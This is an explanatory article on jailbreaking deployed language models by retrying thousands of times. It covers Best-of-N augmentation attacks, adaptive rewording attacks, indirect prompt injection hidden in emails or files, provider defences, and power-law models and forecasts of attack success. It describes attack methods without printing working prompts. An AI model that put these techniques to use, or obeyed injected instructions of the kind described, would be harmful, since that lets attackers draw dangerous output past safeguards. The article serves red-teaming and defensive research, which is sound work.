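# Defending deployed AI models against attackers who can retry thousands of times

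## What happens when an attacker can ask thousands of times?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run these models on their own servers and let people query them through a website or a programming interface. A capable model could help someone commit fraud, write malware or build a weapon, so the companies train it further to carry out benign requests and refuse harmful ones (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026, *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*). A jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful answer from the model despite this training.

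Many jailbreaks depend on clever wording, but an attacker can also just keep asking. A model that refuses a harmful request 99 times in 100 will still answer it about once in 100 tries, and a short script can send thousands of queries. It takes both arithmetic and measurement to work out how fast the attacker's chances grow with the number of tries and what the company running the model (the provider) can do about it.

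### Why the same request gets different answers

A language model generates its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it computes a score for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, and adds it to the text before repeating the process. Two runs on the same question can therefore differ from the first word, and a reply that opens with an apology tends to end very differently from one that opens with a list of steps.

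The sampling temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides every score by the temperature T before converting scores to probabilities, so a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). At T = 1, the draw follows the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely token, and at T = 0 the software always picks it.

Safety training shifts these probabilities so that the model very likely refuses a harmful request, but a harmful answer remains possible. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested this by sending 50 harmful requests, word for word, to Llama 2-7B, a small model from Meta, at a temperature of 0.8. When the model answered each request once, none of the answers was harmful. After 100 answers to each request, half of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer,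 by the stricter of the study's scoring methods. Nguyen and colleagues read this as a sign of "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion". Llama 2 is now old and weak, and some of its answers were incoherent, so the experiment shows that repeating a request can eventually produce a harmful answer, but it is weak evidence of how often that would happen with a current model.

An attacker can also introduce randomness through the input. Two sentences that mean the same thing to a reader can be different strings of tokens to a model, and so lead to different probabilities for what follows. An attacker can exploit this with augmentations, which are random changes to a request's surface form that leave its meaning readable. Each augmented version gives the attacker another chance to succeed, beyond the variation that sampling already provides.

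### Counting successes

In this section, a request is one harmful thing an attacker wants from the model, however the attacker words it. An attempt is one query for that request and the model's answer. N is the number of attempts, and p is the chance that a single attempt on a given request succeeds.

Suppose that p stays the same from one attempt to the next and that the attempts are independent. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − p, the chance that all N fail is (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one success is therefore

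1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p = 0.01, the model refuses 99 times in 100, and every attempt, from the first to the 400th, has the same 1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is about 60% over 90 attempts, the number Nguyen and colleagues use in their example, and about 98% over 400.

When p is small, an attacker needs about 0.69/p attempts for an even chance of success, which is 69 attempts at p = 1% and about 6,900 at p = 0.01%. Someone who can make 10,000 attempts has a better than even chance on any request where p is above roughly one in 14,000. Testing by hand would almost never reveal a weakness that small, because a tester who sent the request 100 times would have a more than 99% chance of seeing only refusals.

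Providers have to consider many requests at once, so the usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR@N), the share of requests that succeed at least once within N attempts. The attack failure rate (AFR@N) is 1 − ASR@N, the share of requests that the model refuses in all N attempts.

ASR@N depends on how p varies across requests, not only on its average. For example, two models could each have an average p of 1% over 100 requests. In the first, every request has p = 1%. In the second, one request always works and the other 99 never do. Both models have an ASR@1 of 1%, but at 400 attempts per request the first reaches 98% while the second stays at 1%. A provider that tests each request once cannot tell which of these models it has. Real models fall somewhere in between, with some requests succeeding after a few attempts and others still failing after thousands.

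The judge is the person or, far more often, the model that decides whether an answer counts as a success, since there can be hundreds of thousands of answers to read. The choice of judge can outweigh every other factor in the result. For one family of attacks, Nguyen and colleagues measured an ASR of 96.0% with a check that only looked for stock refusal phrases, and 2.7% with a model that scored whether the answer was specific and convincing. When they read 50 final answers from one of the target models, 31 merely repeated the request in translation. An ASR is close to meaningless unless the judge is reported too, especially because a judge's rare mistakes also accumulate as N grows.

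### The Best-of-N experiment

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, December 2024) drew attention to repeated attempts as a way to attack models. The experiment used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing models, and tried to get models to comply with each one through sheer repetition.

On each attempt, the software applied a new random combination of augmentations to the request and sent the result to the target model at temperature 1. GPT-4o then graded the answer using HarmBench's grading instructions. The software stopped at the first answer graded harmful or after 10,000 attempts. The attack needs no access to the model's inner workings, and it doesn't use the results of failed attempts to choose later augmentations.

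Hughes and colleagues read every flagged answer themselves and reclassified the mistakes, because an automatic grader with even a tiny error rate will raise some false alarms in 10,000 tries. Since the result of a single run of the loop depends partly on luck, they also resampled the recorded successes and failures into 100 artificial runs and reported the average. Their bar for success was fairly low. An answer counted if it gave the user information relevant to the request, even if it was incomplete, though they describe most of the successes as comprehensive.

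With text inputs, the attack reached an ASR of 89% on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 78% on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 10,000 attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had looked almost perfectly safe when each request was sent once, unaltered, because only one of the 159 requests (0.6%) succeeded. After 100 attempts its ASR was already 41%, more than half the final figure. The attack worked more slowly on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, where the ASR was 0% for a single unaltered request and 50% at the end of the run. Fewer than a third of the successes on the Gemini models came within the first 100 attempts.

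Two of the targets had defences built specifically against jailbreaks. These defences helped, but the attack still succeeded on more than half of the requests to each model. One target was Meta's Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts the model's internal state when it starts to move towards harmful output. Circuit breakers made a large difference, as the attack succeeded on 52% of requests, compared with 94% on an ordinary Llama model of the same size. The other target was Cygnet, a hosted model from the security company Gray Swan that combined circuit breakers with further, undisclosed defences. The attack succeeded on 67% of requests to Cygnet after Hughes and colleagues tuned the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's query.

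The method also worked on other kinds of input. With requests rendered as images, 7,200 attempts gave attack success rates between 25% and 88% on six models. With spoken requests, the rates were between 59% and 87% on four models.

The attack worked so well because it varied the requests. Plain repetition was much weaker. Over 500 attempts with text, augmented requests achieved 3.5 to 22 times the attack success rate of unaltered ones, depending on the model. Hughes and colleagues found no particular augmentation that worked reliably. When they resent the exact text that had produced a harmful answer, it did so again only about 30% of the time, and they found no meaningful link between the augmentations that worked and the content of the request. Variety itself helps the attacker, so much that the attack kept most of its effectiveness on most text models even at temperature 0.

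The work appeared the following year at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. That version (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2025) adds reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 to the list of systems that the attack gets past. By then the experiment had also become a reference point because ASR rose with N so regularly that Hughes and colleagues could describe the relationship with a power law. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), which studies the same attack on models with public weights, disputes the fixed form of that claim.

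The percentages are out of date, since every model tested now has successors. The test also deliberately left out some of the protections a provider can add around a model. For instance, Hughes and colleagues switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, on the reasonable assumption that an attacker would do the same.

### What the models of 2026 have changed

Random disguises now rarely work, at least in small numbers. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran several families of automated attack against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises, which apply a set transformation to the request without adapting to the model's responses, succeeded in 0.17% of 46,956 attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% of as many against Fable 5, with about six attempts per request. These results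 show that p is now very low on average for this kind of attack, but they don't show what ASR would be after 10,000 attempts per request.

Attacks that adapt did considerably better. In the strongest, a second model reads the target's refusals and searches for a wording that avoids them, using at most a few dozen queries per request. It succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. Rewriting beyond the first one or two rounds added few successes. In 2024, random attempts succeeded against GPT-4o on half of the HarmBench requests within 100 tries, so this looks like real progress, though the two studies use different requests and very different judges. Franco counted a success only if at least four out of five judge models agreed. The share of the same 6,840 answers called harmful ranged from 20.0% to 66.5%, depending on the judge.

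The newest model Franco tested, Fable 5.1, was the most vulnerable to the two attack families that all three models faced. These attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time against Fable 5.1, 5.8% against Opus 4.8 and 2.7% against Fable 5. Part of the gap may be due to Franco using a different attacking model in the later round, but much of it comes from a single weakness in Fable 5.1. A one-shot persuasive rewording, with no search, worked on 7.6% of requests against Fable 5.1 and 0.4% against Fable 5.

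The best current figures by number of attempts are for a related problem, indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the user hides an instruction in an email, web page or file, hoping that the user's AI agent will read and obey it. The arithmetic is the same, with a test scenario in place of a request. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the safety report that accompanies the model's release) gives results at 1, 10 and 15 attempts on a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK and US government AI institutes. Figures for two older models come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and from the technology news site VentureBeat, which took its numbers from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6.

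| Model and test | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | Longest run | Longest run if p were the same everywhere | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% at 100 | 99% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use, no added safeguards | 17.8% | – | 78.6% at 200 | over 99.9% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 Gray Swan benchmark | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% at 15 | 8.6% | Anthropic |
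| Claude Opus 5, 2026 Gray Swan benchmark | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% at 15 | 5.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 2026 Gray Swan benchmark | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% at 15 | 1.5% | Anthropic |

The rows come from different tests, so comparing them means little except within the 2026 benchmark. In every row, the attack success rate rises steeply with the number of attempts, roughly tenfold between 1 and 15 attempts even for the most robust model. But it rises more slowly than the single-request formula predicts from the one-attempt rate (fifth column). Some scenarios are easy to attack and succeed early, while others are harder, so the average p overstates the success rate of later attempts. The gap between predicted and actual success is widest for Opus 4.5, at about 36 percentage points. If every attack had a 4.7% chance of success per attempt, almost all would have succeeded within 100 attempts,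 but more than a third were still failing.

Fable 5.1's 1.0% is a large improvement. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Some of the improvement comes from the classifiers Anthropic ran with its models. These hand suspicious tasks to an older Claude model, which happened in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs. The other developers' models may not have had comparable protection.

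Robustness on that benchmark also does not carry over to an attacker trained on the scenarios it will face. In a second test reported by Anthropic, set in coding environments, Gray Swan optimised an automated attacker on 40 scenarios and then gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Claude Opus 5, an earlier version of this attacker succeeded in 2.7% of its attempts and broke 27 of the 40 scenarios at least once. A stronger version succeeded in 91% and broke all 40. Anthropic calls the test deliberately permissive, since a real attacker would rarely know the target so well and would risk detection by trying so often. Both points are fair, but the second holds only if someone is watching for repeated attempts.

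Results by number of attempts are scarce outside Anthropic. A comparison that VentureBeat published in June 2026 found them in Anthropic's documents but not in those of OpenAI, Google or Meta. In August OpenAI added prompt-injection results for its GPT-5.6 models, again as single rates. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. The 0.05% rate is reassuring for a user who meets one attack, but it doesn't show how often an attacker who keeps trying would succeed. If every attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of working, an attacker would have a better than 99% chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts. If instead one target in 2,000 always failed and the rest never did, the chance of breaking a randomly chosen target would stay at 0.05% however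 many times the attacker tried.

None of these 2026 tests made more than 200 attempts on a single target, a fiftieth of the number allowed in the original experiment. The reasons are practical. *Escaping Alignment* covers only mid-sized models with public weights because its authors lacked the computing power to test frontier models and the providers' terms of service forbid such tests. Long runs of failed attempts have been reported, but they are limited evidence of security. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, discussed a case in which 6,000 attempts to subvert an AI assistant had failed, and warned that this did not guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. Even for an unsophisticated attacker, the result does not put a very tight limit on the chance of success. If each attempt had one chance in 2,000 of succeeding, 6,000 failures in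 a row would still happen about one time in 20.

### What a provider can do about it

Everything that follows concerns models that a provider hosts. Every attempt to attack such a model passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can defend it in several ways. It can fix the sampling temperature. It can run an output classifier, a separate model that checks answers, sometimes together with the prompt, and blocks harmful ones. It can limit how many queries a customer sends per minute or per day, and charge for each. It can also use account-level monitoring, which judges a user by the pattern of many queries and makes someone who sends 10,000 variants of one request easier to spot.

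These measures are separate from the model itself. Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it sells one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

None of this applies to a model whose weights, the numbers that make it up, can be downloaded. Whoever holds the weights sets the temperature, can leave out the classifier, and isn't subject to any rate limit or account team. They can also remove the refusals altogether. Franco's attacking models were open-weight models with their safety training removed, running on local hardware. The only defences left in a downloaded model are those inside the weights, and the number of attempts doesn't matter once the owner can remove them.

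Ranking defences for a hosted model by how many attempts they stop can mislead, as Anthropic's coding test shows. Its prompt-injection probes, a safeguard that inspects incoming content before the model acts on it, cut the stronger attacker's success against Opus 5 from 91% of attempts to 18%, but over 200 attempts the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios. Against the weaker attacker, the same probes cut success from 2.7% of attempts to 0.4%, and the number of broken scenarios fell from 27 to 11. A fivefold or sevenfold reduction per attempt can therefore prevent many scenarios from being broken or none, depending on how many attempts the attacker has and how the remaining chance of success is spread across scenarios.

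A graph of AFR@N with logarithmic scales on both axes makes the distinction clearer. If the failure rate follows a power law, it falls along a straight line,

AFR@N ≈ A · N^(−b),

where b, the exponent, is the steepness of the line and A, the offset, sets its height. The defender wants b small and A high. Suppose b is 0.3. Each tenfold increase in attempts then halves the share of requests that are still safe. A defence that doubles A doubles that share at every N, and the attacker cancels the gain by making ten times as many attempts. Suppose instead that a defence lowers b to 0.1. Halving the safe share now takes about a thousand times as many attempts, and halving it again takes another factor of a thousand.

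An attacker with a script may well be able to make ten times as many attempts, but a thousandfold increase that compounds is much harder to manage. The provider therefore needs to know which of its defences change the exponent and which only move the offset.

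## Why does the failure rate fall as a power law?

If each attempt independently has probability p of succeeding, a request survives N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N. This probability falls exponentially with N, so repeated attempts on a single request do not by themselves produce a power law. A request with p = 1% has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts but only about one chance in 23,000 of surviving 1,000. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.3, the same tenfold increase in attempts only halves the failure rate.

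Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out and resolved this conflict in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. In the earlier *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues let language models attempt each of a set of maths problems 10,000 times. The share of problems solved at least once followed a power law of the same form as the one for jailbreaks. Solving a maths problem doesn't involve getting past a refusal, so the explanation probably lies in the statistics of repeated attempts rather than in safety training.

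Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the failure rate for each request falls exponentially, while the average over many requests falls much more slowly because p differs enormously between requests. When they plotted each maths problem and each of the 159 HarmBench requests separately, the individual curves fell exponentially. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they calculated each request's whole curve from the number of successes in its pool of attempts, using a formula that treats the attempts as interchangeable, which was almost bound to produce a nearly exponential curve. The attack's design is a better reason to believe in exponential decay. Every attempt draws a fresh augmentation and a fresh answer, and the attacker learns nothing from failures, so p (averaged over all the augmentations the software might draw) should stay the same from one attempt to the next.

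### Two ways to write the law

The curve that Hughes and colleagues fitted to their results was

−log(ASR@N) = a · N^(−b),

with log the natural logarithm. This looks different from AFR@N = A · N^(−b), but the two nearly coincide once most requests have succeeded. ASR is 1 − AFR, and −log(1 − x) is close to x when x is small. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this approximation to show that the fitted formula agrees with a power law for AFR at large N. At an AFR of 0.10, −log(ASR) is 0.105. At 0.25 it is 0.29, and at 0.50 it is 0.69, which is no longer close.

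The logarithmic form works better at small N. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fitted a of 3.4 implies an ASR of about 3% on the first attempt. If the power law described the AFR directly, the same a would imply a first-attempt AFR of 3.4, which is impossible because a rate can't exceed 1.

Schaeffer and colleagues' fits for text attacks give these values. The last column follows from b alone.

| Target model | a | b | Increase in attempts that halves −log(ASR) |
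|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.296 | 0.256 | 15-fold |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6.158 | 0.303 | 10-fold |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.436 | 0.312 | 9-fold |
| GPT-4o | 3.639 | 0.395 | 6-fold |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.630 | 0.448 | 5-fold |
| GPT-4o Mini | 3.637 | 0.492 | 4-fold |

Hughes and colleagues describe the slope as consistent across many models and the intercept as varying. The exponents are within a factor of two of each other, but the difference between a 4-fold and a 15-fold increase is considerable for an attacker.

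The approximation also affects how to read these exponents. Gemini 1.5 Pro still refused half of the requests after 10,000 attempts, and at that failure rate −log(ASR) falls about 1.4 times as steeply as AFR on a log-log graph. Gemini's fitted exponent of 0.256 therefore corresponds to an AFR slope of only about 0.18. For GPT-4o, which refused 11% of requests by the end, the two slopes differ by about 6%.

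### Four groups of requests

An invented example shows how several fast exponential declines can average out to a slow one. Suppose requests fall into four equal groups, with p = 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The table gives the share of each group that the model still refuses after N attempts.

| p | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
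| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| All requests (AFR@N) | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.09 |

Each group's failure rate falls most of the way to zero as N grows about tenfold around N = 1/p. By 1,000 attempts, the first two groups' rates are close to zero, and almost all of the remaining average comes from the two hardest groups. The attack slows down because it succeeds on the easy requests first and those left are increasingly hard, although no individual request becomes harder.

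AFR falls slowly for this mixture, but it doesn't follow a power law. It drops by about 0.24 with each tenfold increase in N, whereas a power law would divide it by the same factor each time. The slow decline also ends abruptly because there is no fifth group, and at 100,000 attempts AFR is about 0.00001. Schaeffer and colleagues analyze the continuous version, with p spread evenly on a logarithmic scale down to some minimum, and find that the failure rate eventually falls exponentially there too.

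Changing the sizes of the groups gives a true power law. Suppose half of the requests have p = 0.1, a quarter have 0.01, an eighth have 0.001, and so on without end. AFR is then 0.65, 0.33, 0.16 and 0.08 at the same four values of N. It halves with every tenfold increase in N, so the exponent is 0.30. The exponent depends on how quickly requests become scarcer as they get harder.

### The theorem

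The general result replaces the separate groups with a density f(p), which describes how requests are spread over all values of p. The share of requests with p in a narrow range of width dp is f(p) dp. Averaging the failure probability over requests gives

AFR@N = ∫ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp,

with p running from 0 to 1. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the density behaves like C · p^(b − 1) as p approaches zero, for some positive constants C and b, then for large N

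AFR@N ≈ C · Γ(b) · N^(−b).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers. For a given b, Γ(b) is a constant, about 2.99 when b = 0.3.

The derivation takes three steps. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so exp(−Np) can stand in for (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.001 and N = 1,000, the two differ only in the fourth decimal place. Next, exp(−Np) is tiny unless p is at most a few times 1/N. At p = 10/N it is already below 0.00005. When N is large, only requests with p near zero still count, so C · p^(b − 1) can replace the full density, and extending the integral to infinity adds almost nothing:

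AFR@N ≈ C ∫ p^(b − 1) exp(−Np) dp.

Finally, substitute u = Np. Since p = u/N and dp = du/N, the powers of N come out in front:

AFR@N ≈ C · N^(−b) ∫ u^(b − 1) exp(−u) du.

The remaining integral doesn't involve N, and it is the definition of Γ(b).

In the notation of the log-log graph, the offset A is C · Γ(b), and the exponent b depends only on the shape of the density near zero. Integrating the density shows that the share of requests with p below x is (C/b) · x^b. With b = 0.3, the share of requests that the model still refuses after N attempts is about nine tenths of the share with p below 1/N. Ten times as many attempts let the attacker reach requests that are ten times harder, and the gain depends on how many such requests there are.

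If b = 1, the density is flat near zero. For example, when p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, AFR@N is exactly 1/(N + 1), so 1% of requests remain unbroken after 99 attempts. If b is below 1, as in every fit in the table of models, the density grows without limit as p approaches zero, so very hard requests are relatively common. If no request has a p below some positive minimum, or all requests share the same p, AFR eventually falls exponentially.

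Conversely, if AFR falls as A · N^(−b) at large N, the density near zero must behave like (A/Γ(b)) · p^(b − 1). This result requires some mild conditions, chiefly that the density is continuous near zero and that no share of the requests has p = 0. Requests that can never succeed would create a floor below which AFR could not fall, however long the attack continued.

### The evidence from HarmBench

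Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation by estimating p for each of the 159 HarmBench requests on each model, using records from the Best-of-N experiment. For the models that had followed a power law, the distribution of estimates near zero had roughly the shape the theorem requires. Even the easiest requests typically had a p one or two orders of magnitude below 1, so the fitted distributions needed an extra parameter for the maximum.

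Schaeffer and colleagues then estimated b in two ways, once from the slope of the attack curve and once from the distribution of p. The two estimates agreed closely for the maths problems but less well for the jailbreaks, and they suspect this is because of how the jailbreak data was collected. The maths experiment made 10,000 attempts at every problem, but the jailbreak software worked in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success. A single success gives only a rough estimate of p. If p is 1 in 1,000, the first success can easily come after 100 attempts or 3,000.

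The data and the fitting method also give reasons for caution about the tail. An experiment with 10,000 attempts can't measure a p far below 1 in 10,000. It can only count the requests that never succeeded, which were about 35 of the 159 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 17 or 18 for GPT-4o. The theorem concerns the limit as p approaches zero, and the data stop well short of it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that shares several authors with the original, found that the method for fitting the distribution is biased. On simulated problems with p spread evenly between 0 and 1, it put too much weight on the hardest ones. An error in that direction makes b look too small, so a model looks more robust at large N than it is.

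None of this casts much doubt on the basic mechanism, since requests plainly differ in difficulty. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by the number of attempts each one took, and the rankings were similar across most models, with correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. Much of the spread in p therefore comes from the requests themselves rather than from luck in a single run. The exception was the model with circuit breakers, whose ranking correlated with the others at only 0.3 to 0.5. That defence seems to have changed which requests were hard, as well as making them harder overall.

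It is less clear why the spread should have the shape that gives a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures. The first is that benchmark designers deliberately include a range of difficulties, so that the problems are not all too easy or all too hard. The second is that researchers are more likely to notice and publish a clean power law than an untidy curve. If either is right, the exponent partly reflects how people build and choose benchmarks, and real attackers' requests may not have the same spread.

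Llama 3 8B is the clearest exception to the law, and it supports the explanation. Its −log(ASR) fell faster than any power law. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the attack succeeded on every request within its budget, so there was no tail of very hard requests to slow the average's decline. *Escaping Alignment* shows that AFR eventually falls exponentially for any finite set of requests, because it is a sum of finitely many exponentials and the hardest request dominates once N passes 1/p for that request. Llama 3 8B may differ from the other models mainly in having reached this exponential stage before 10,000 attempts.

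Hughes and colleagues, however, report an attack success rate of 94% for Llama 3 8B, which leaves about ten requests where the attack failed. This is probably because of how the responses were graded. The attack stopped as soon as an automatic grader flagged a response, even if it had attempts left. If people later rejected that flag, the request counted as a failure. Hughes and colleagues warn that the resulting plateau wrongly suggests a limit. Every request may well have produced a flag, while only 94% produced a harmful answer.

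An unchecked judge would distort the curve in the opposite direction. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, no request could have a measured p much below 1 in 10,000. The hard tail would vanish from the data, and a real power law would seem to turn into an exponential.

### A typical curve

For example, AFR@N = 2N^(−0.3) gives 0.50 at 100 attempts, 0.25 at 1,000 and 0.13 at 10,000. GPT-4o's curve in the Best-of-N experiment was similar, falling from 50% to 11% between 100 and 10,000 attempts. The formula is only meaningful from about N = 30, where it gives 0.72. At 10 attempts it gives 1.00, and below that, impossible values above 1.

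Each further halving of the number of unbroken requests takes about ten times as many total attempts, so the first 100 attempts break half of the requests, the next 900 break another quarter, and the next 9,000 break another eighth.

The theorem also implies that, for such a curve, about 28% of requests have a p below 1 in 1,000, 14% below 1 in 10,000, and 3.5% below 1 in a million.

The exponent depends on this whole population of requests, the attack and the judge. Feng and colleagues stress that their fitted values are specific to the chosen requests and method, and are not universal constants. In one of their tests against GPT-4.1-mini, random augmentations had a lower success rate than a rival attack on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the 15th, so the same model had a different curve for each attack.

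Changing the set of requests can affect the offset and the exponent differently. Doubling the set by adding requests that the model always answers halves AFR at every N but leaves b unchanged, because the hard tail keeps its shape. Removing every request with a p below 1 in 10,000 would barely change the start of the curve, but at large N AFR would no longer follow a power law. A benchmark full of easy requests can make a model look weak, and one without very hard requests can make the attack seem to progress faster than it would on a broader set.

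### One request or many

When an attacker wants one particular answer, the chance of still having failed after N attempts falls exponentially rather than as a power law. It is about exp(−Np), where p is that request's chance of success on each attempt, and the attacker needs 1/p attempts on average.

In the running example, AFR is 0.13 at 10,000 attempts, but few requests have close to a 13% chance of surviving that many. The average mostly combines requests that have almost no chance of surviving with requests that are almost certain to survive. A request with p = 1 in 1,000 has about a 0.005% chance, one with p = 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance, and one with p = 1 in 1,000,000 has a 99% chance.

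In practice, the attacker doesn't know p but can learn about it from failures, since a request that has failed 1,000 times is probably one of the hard ones. Under the power law, after N failed attempts on a request, the next attempt has an average chance of about b/N of succeeding. For b = 0.3, that is 0.3% after 100 failures and 0.003% after 10,000. An attacker who would accept any of several harmful answers therefore does better to switch requests after many failures, though one who needs a specific answer doesn't have that option. In the running example, 100 attempts on a new request have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, whereas a request that has already failed 1,000 times needs 9,000 more attempts for the same chance.

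This analysis assumes that p stays fixed and that attempts are independent. Kazdan and colleagues note that this excludes adaptive jailbreaks, in which the attacker uses earlier answers to choose the next prompt. Such an attacker may raise p along the way and succeed in far fewer attempts than the 1/p expected if p stayed fixed.

The difference between one request and many matters to a provider that has a short list of answers its model must never give, such as working instructions for a biological weapon. A low exponent on a broad benchmark gives little assurance if one item on that list is easy to elicit. To keep an attacker's chance of success below 1% over 10,000 random attempts at a single item, the provider needs p for that item to be below about one in a million. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three million attempts with no successes.

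## Does the power law hold at larger budgets, and can it be forecast?

An attacker may be able to make far more attempts than a tester can. If the failure rate followed a power law exactly, it would form a straight line on log-log axes, and a tester could measure a model over a few hundred attempts and extend the line. The line is nearly straight over a tenfold extension, but recent measurements suggest that it bends, usually in the attacker's favour.

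### Forecasts over a tenfold increase

Hughes and colleagues made the first forecasts of this kind by fitting the power law to each model's results over 1,000 attempts and extending it to the end of the experiment. For text, the forecast ASR at 10,000 attempts was off by an average of 4.4 percentage points. For images and speech, where the runs ended at 7,200 attempts, the average errors were 6.3 and 2.5 points. The forecasts were accurate for models with a low final ASR, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but consistently too low for models with a high one.

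A four-point error can matter a lot when few requests remain unbroken. If the true ASR is 89% and the forecast is 85%, the forecast puts the unbroken share at 15% instead of 11%, which overstates it by more than a third.

Feng and colleagues forecast from less data. Their method, SABER, starts from 100 attempts at every request and uses the number of successes on each to forecast ASR at 1,000 attempts. It assumes that p follows a Beta distribution across requests, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with density proportional to

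p^(α − 1) · (1 − p)^(β − 1).

Near zero the second factor is close to 1, so the density has the shape the tail theorem requires, with α as the exponent b. A small α means very hard requests are common, and a large β means easy ones are rare. Under this distribution, a request that has failed i times has an average chance of α/(α + β + i) of succeeding on the next attempt. Multiplying the corresponding chances of failure from i = 0 to N − 1 gives AFR@N exactly, and for large N the product falls as N^(−α).

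SABER picks the α and β that make the observed counts most likely, so 100 failures suggest that a request's p is small but don't determine how small. Feng and colleagues compare SABER with a naive method that uses each request's observed success rate as its p. Under the naive method, a request with no success in 100 attempts gets p = 0 and is forecast never to break, while a request with at least one success is almost certain to break within 1,000. The naive forecast for 1,000 attempts is therefore practically the same as the ASR observed at 100.

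The most accurate version of SABER usually anchors the curve at the last measured point:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α,

where n is the number of attempts actually made. The measured failure rate at n fixes the height of the curve, so the tester has to estimate only α. A larger α means that success grows faster with N. (A sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formula is clear.)

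To test the method, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts at each of the 159 HarmBench requests, then drew 100 of them at random and forecast from those. They did this for all 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges. For random text augmentations, SABER's average error was 1.66 points, against 12.04 for the naive method.

| Target model | Judge | Measured ASR@1000 | Naive forecast | SABER forecast |
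|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench classifier | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench classifier | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.1-mini | 88.0% | 65.4% | 88.9% |

The formula can also run backwards, to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs for a given ASR:

N ≈ n · [(1 − ASR@n) / (1 − target ASR)]^(1/α).

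SABER used data from 200 attempts per request to predict that random augmentations would reach a 95% success rate on Llama 3.1 8B after 466 attempts. The true number was 484. In two cases with another attack, it predicted 382 attempts when the true number was 320, and 197 when the true number was 223.

None of these cases goes far beyond the 200 attempts already made. Longer extrapolations are much riskier because the formula raises the ratio to the power 1/α. Reducing the failure rate tenfold takes about 2,150 times as many attempts if α is 0.30, but only 720 times as many if α is 0.35. After a tenfold increase in attempts, the same uncertainty in α changes the forecast failure rate by just 11%. Forecasting the ASR at a given budget is therefore much safer than forecasting the budget needed to reach a given ASR.

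The fitted distributions also explain why random augmentations had overtaken ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1-mini by the 15th attempt. ADV-LLM, which adds machine-generated text to each request, had a fit of α = 0.16 and β = 0.44. This implies an average p of about 27% but also many very hard requests. Random augmentations had α = 0.37 and β = 2.14, which implies an average p of about 15% but far fewer very hard requests. A test with one attempt per request would have rated ADV-LLM more dangerous, but by 1,000 attempts it had broken 75% of the requests and random augmentations 93%.

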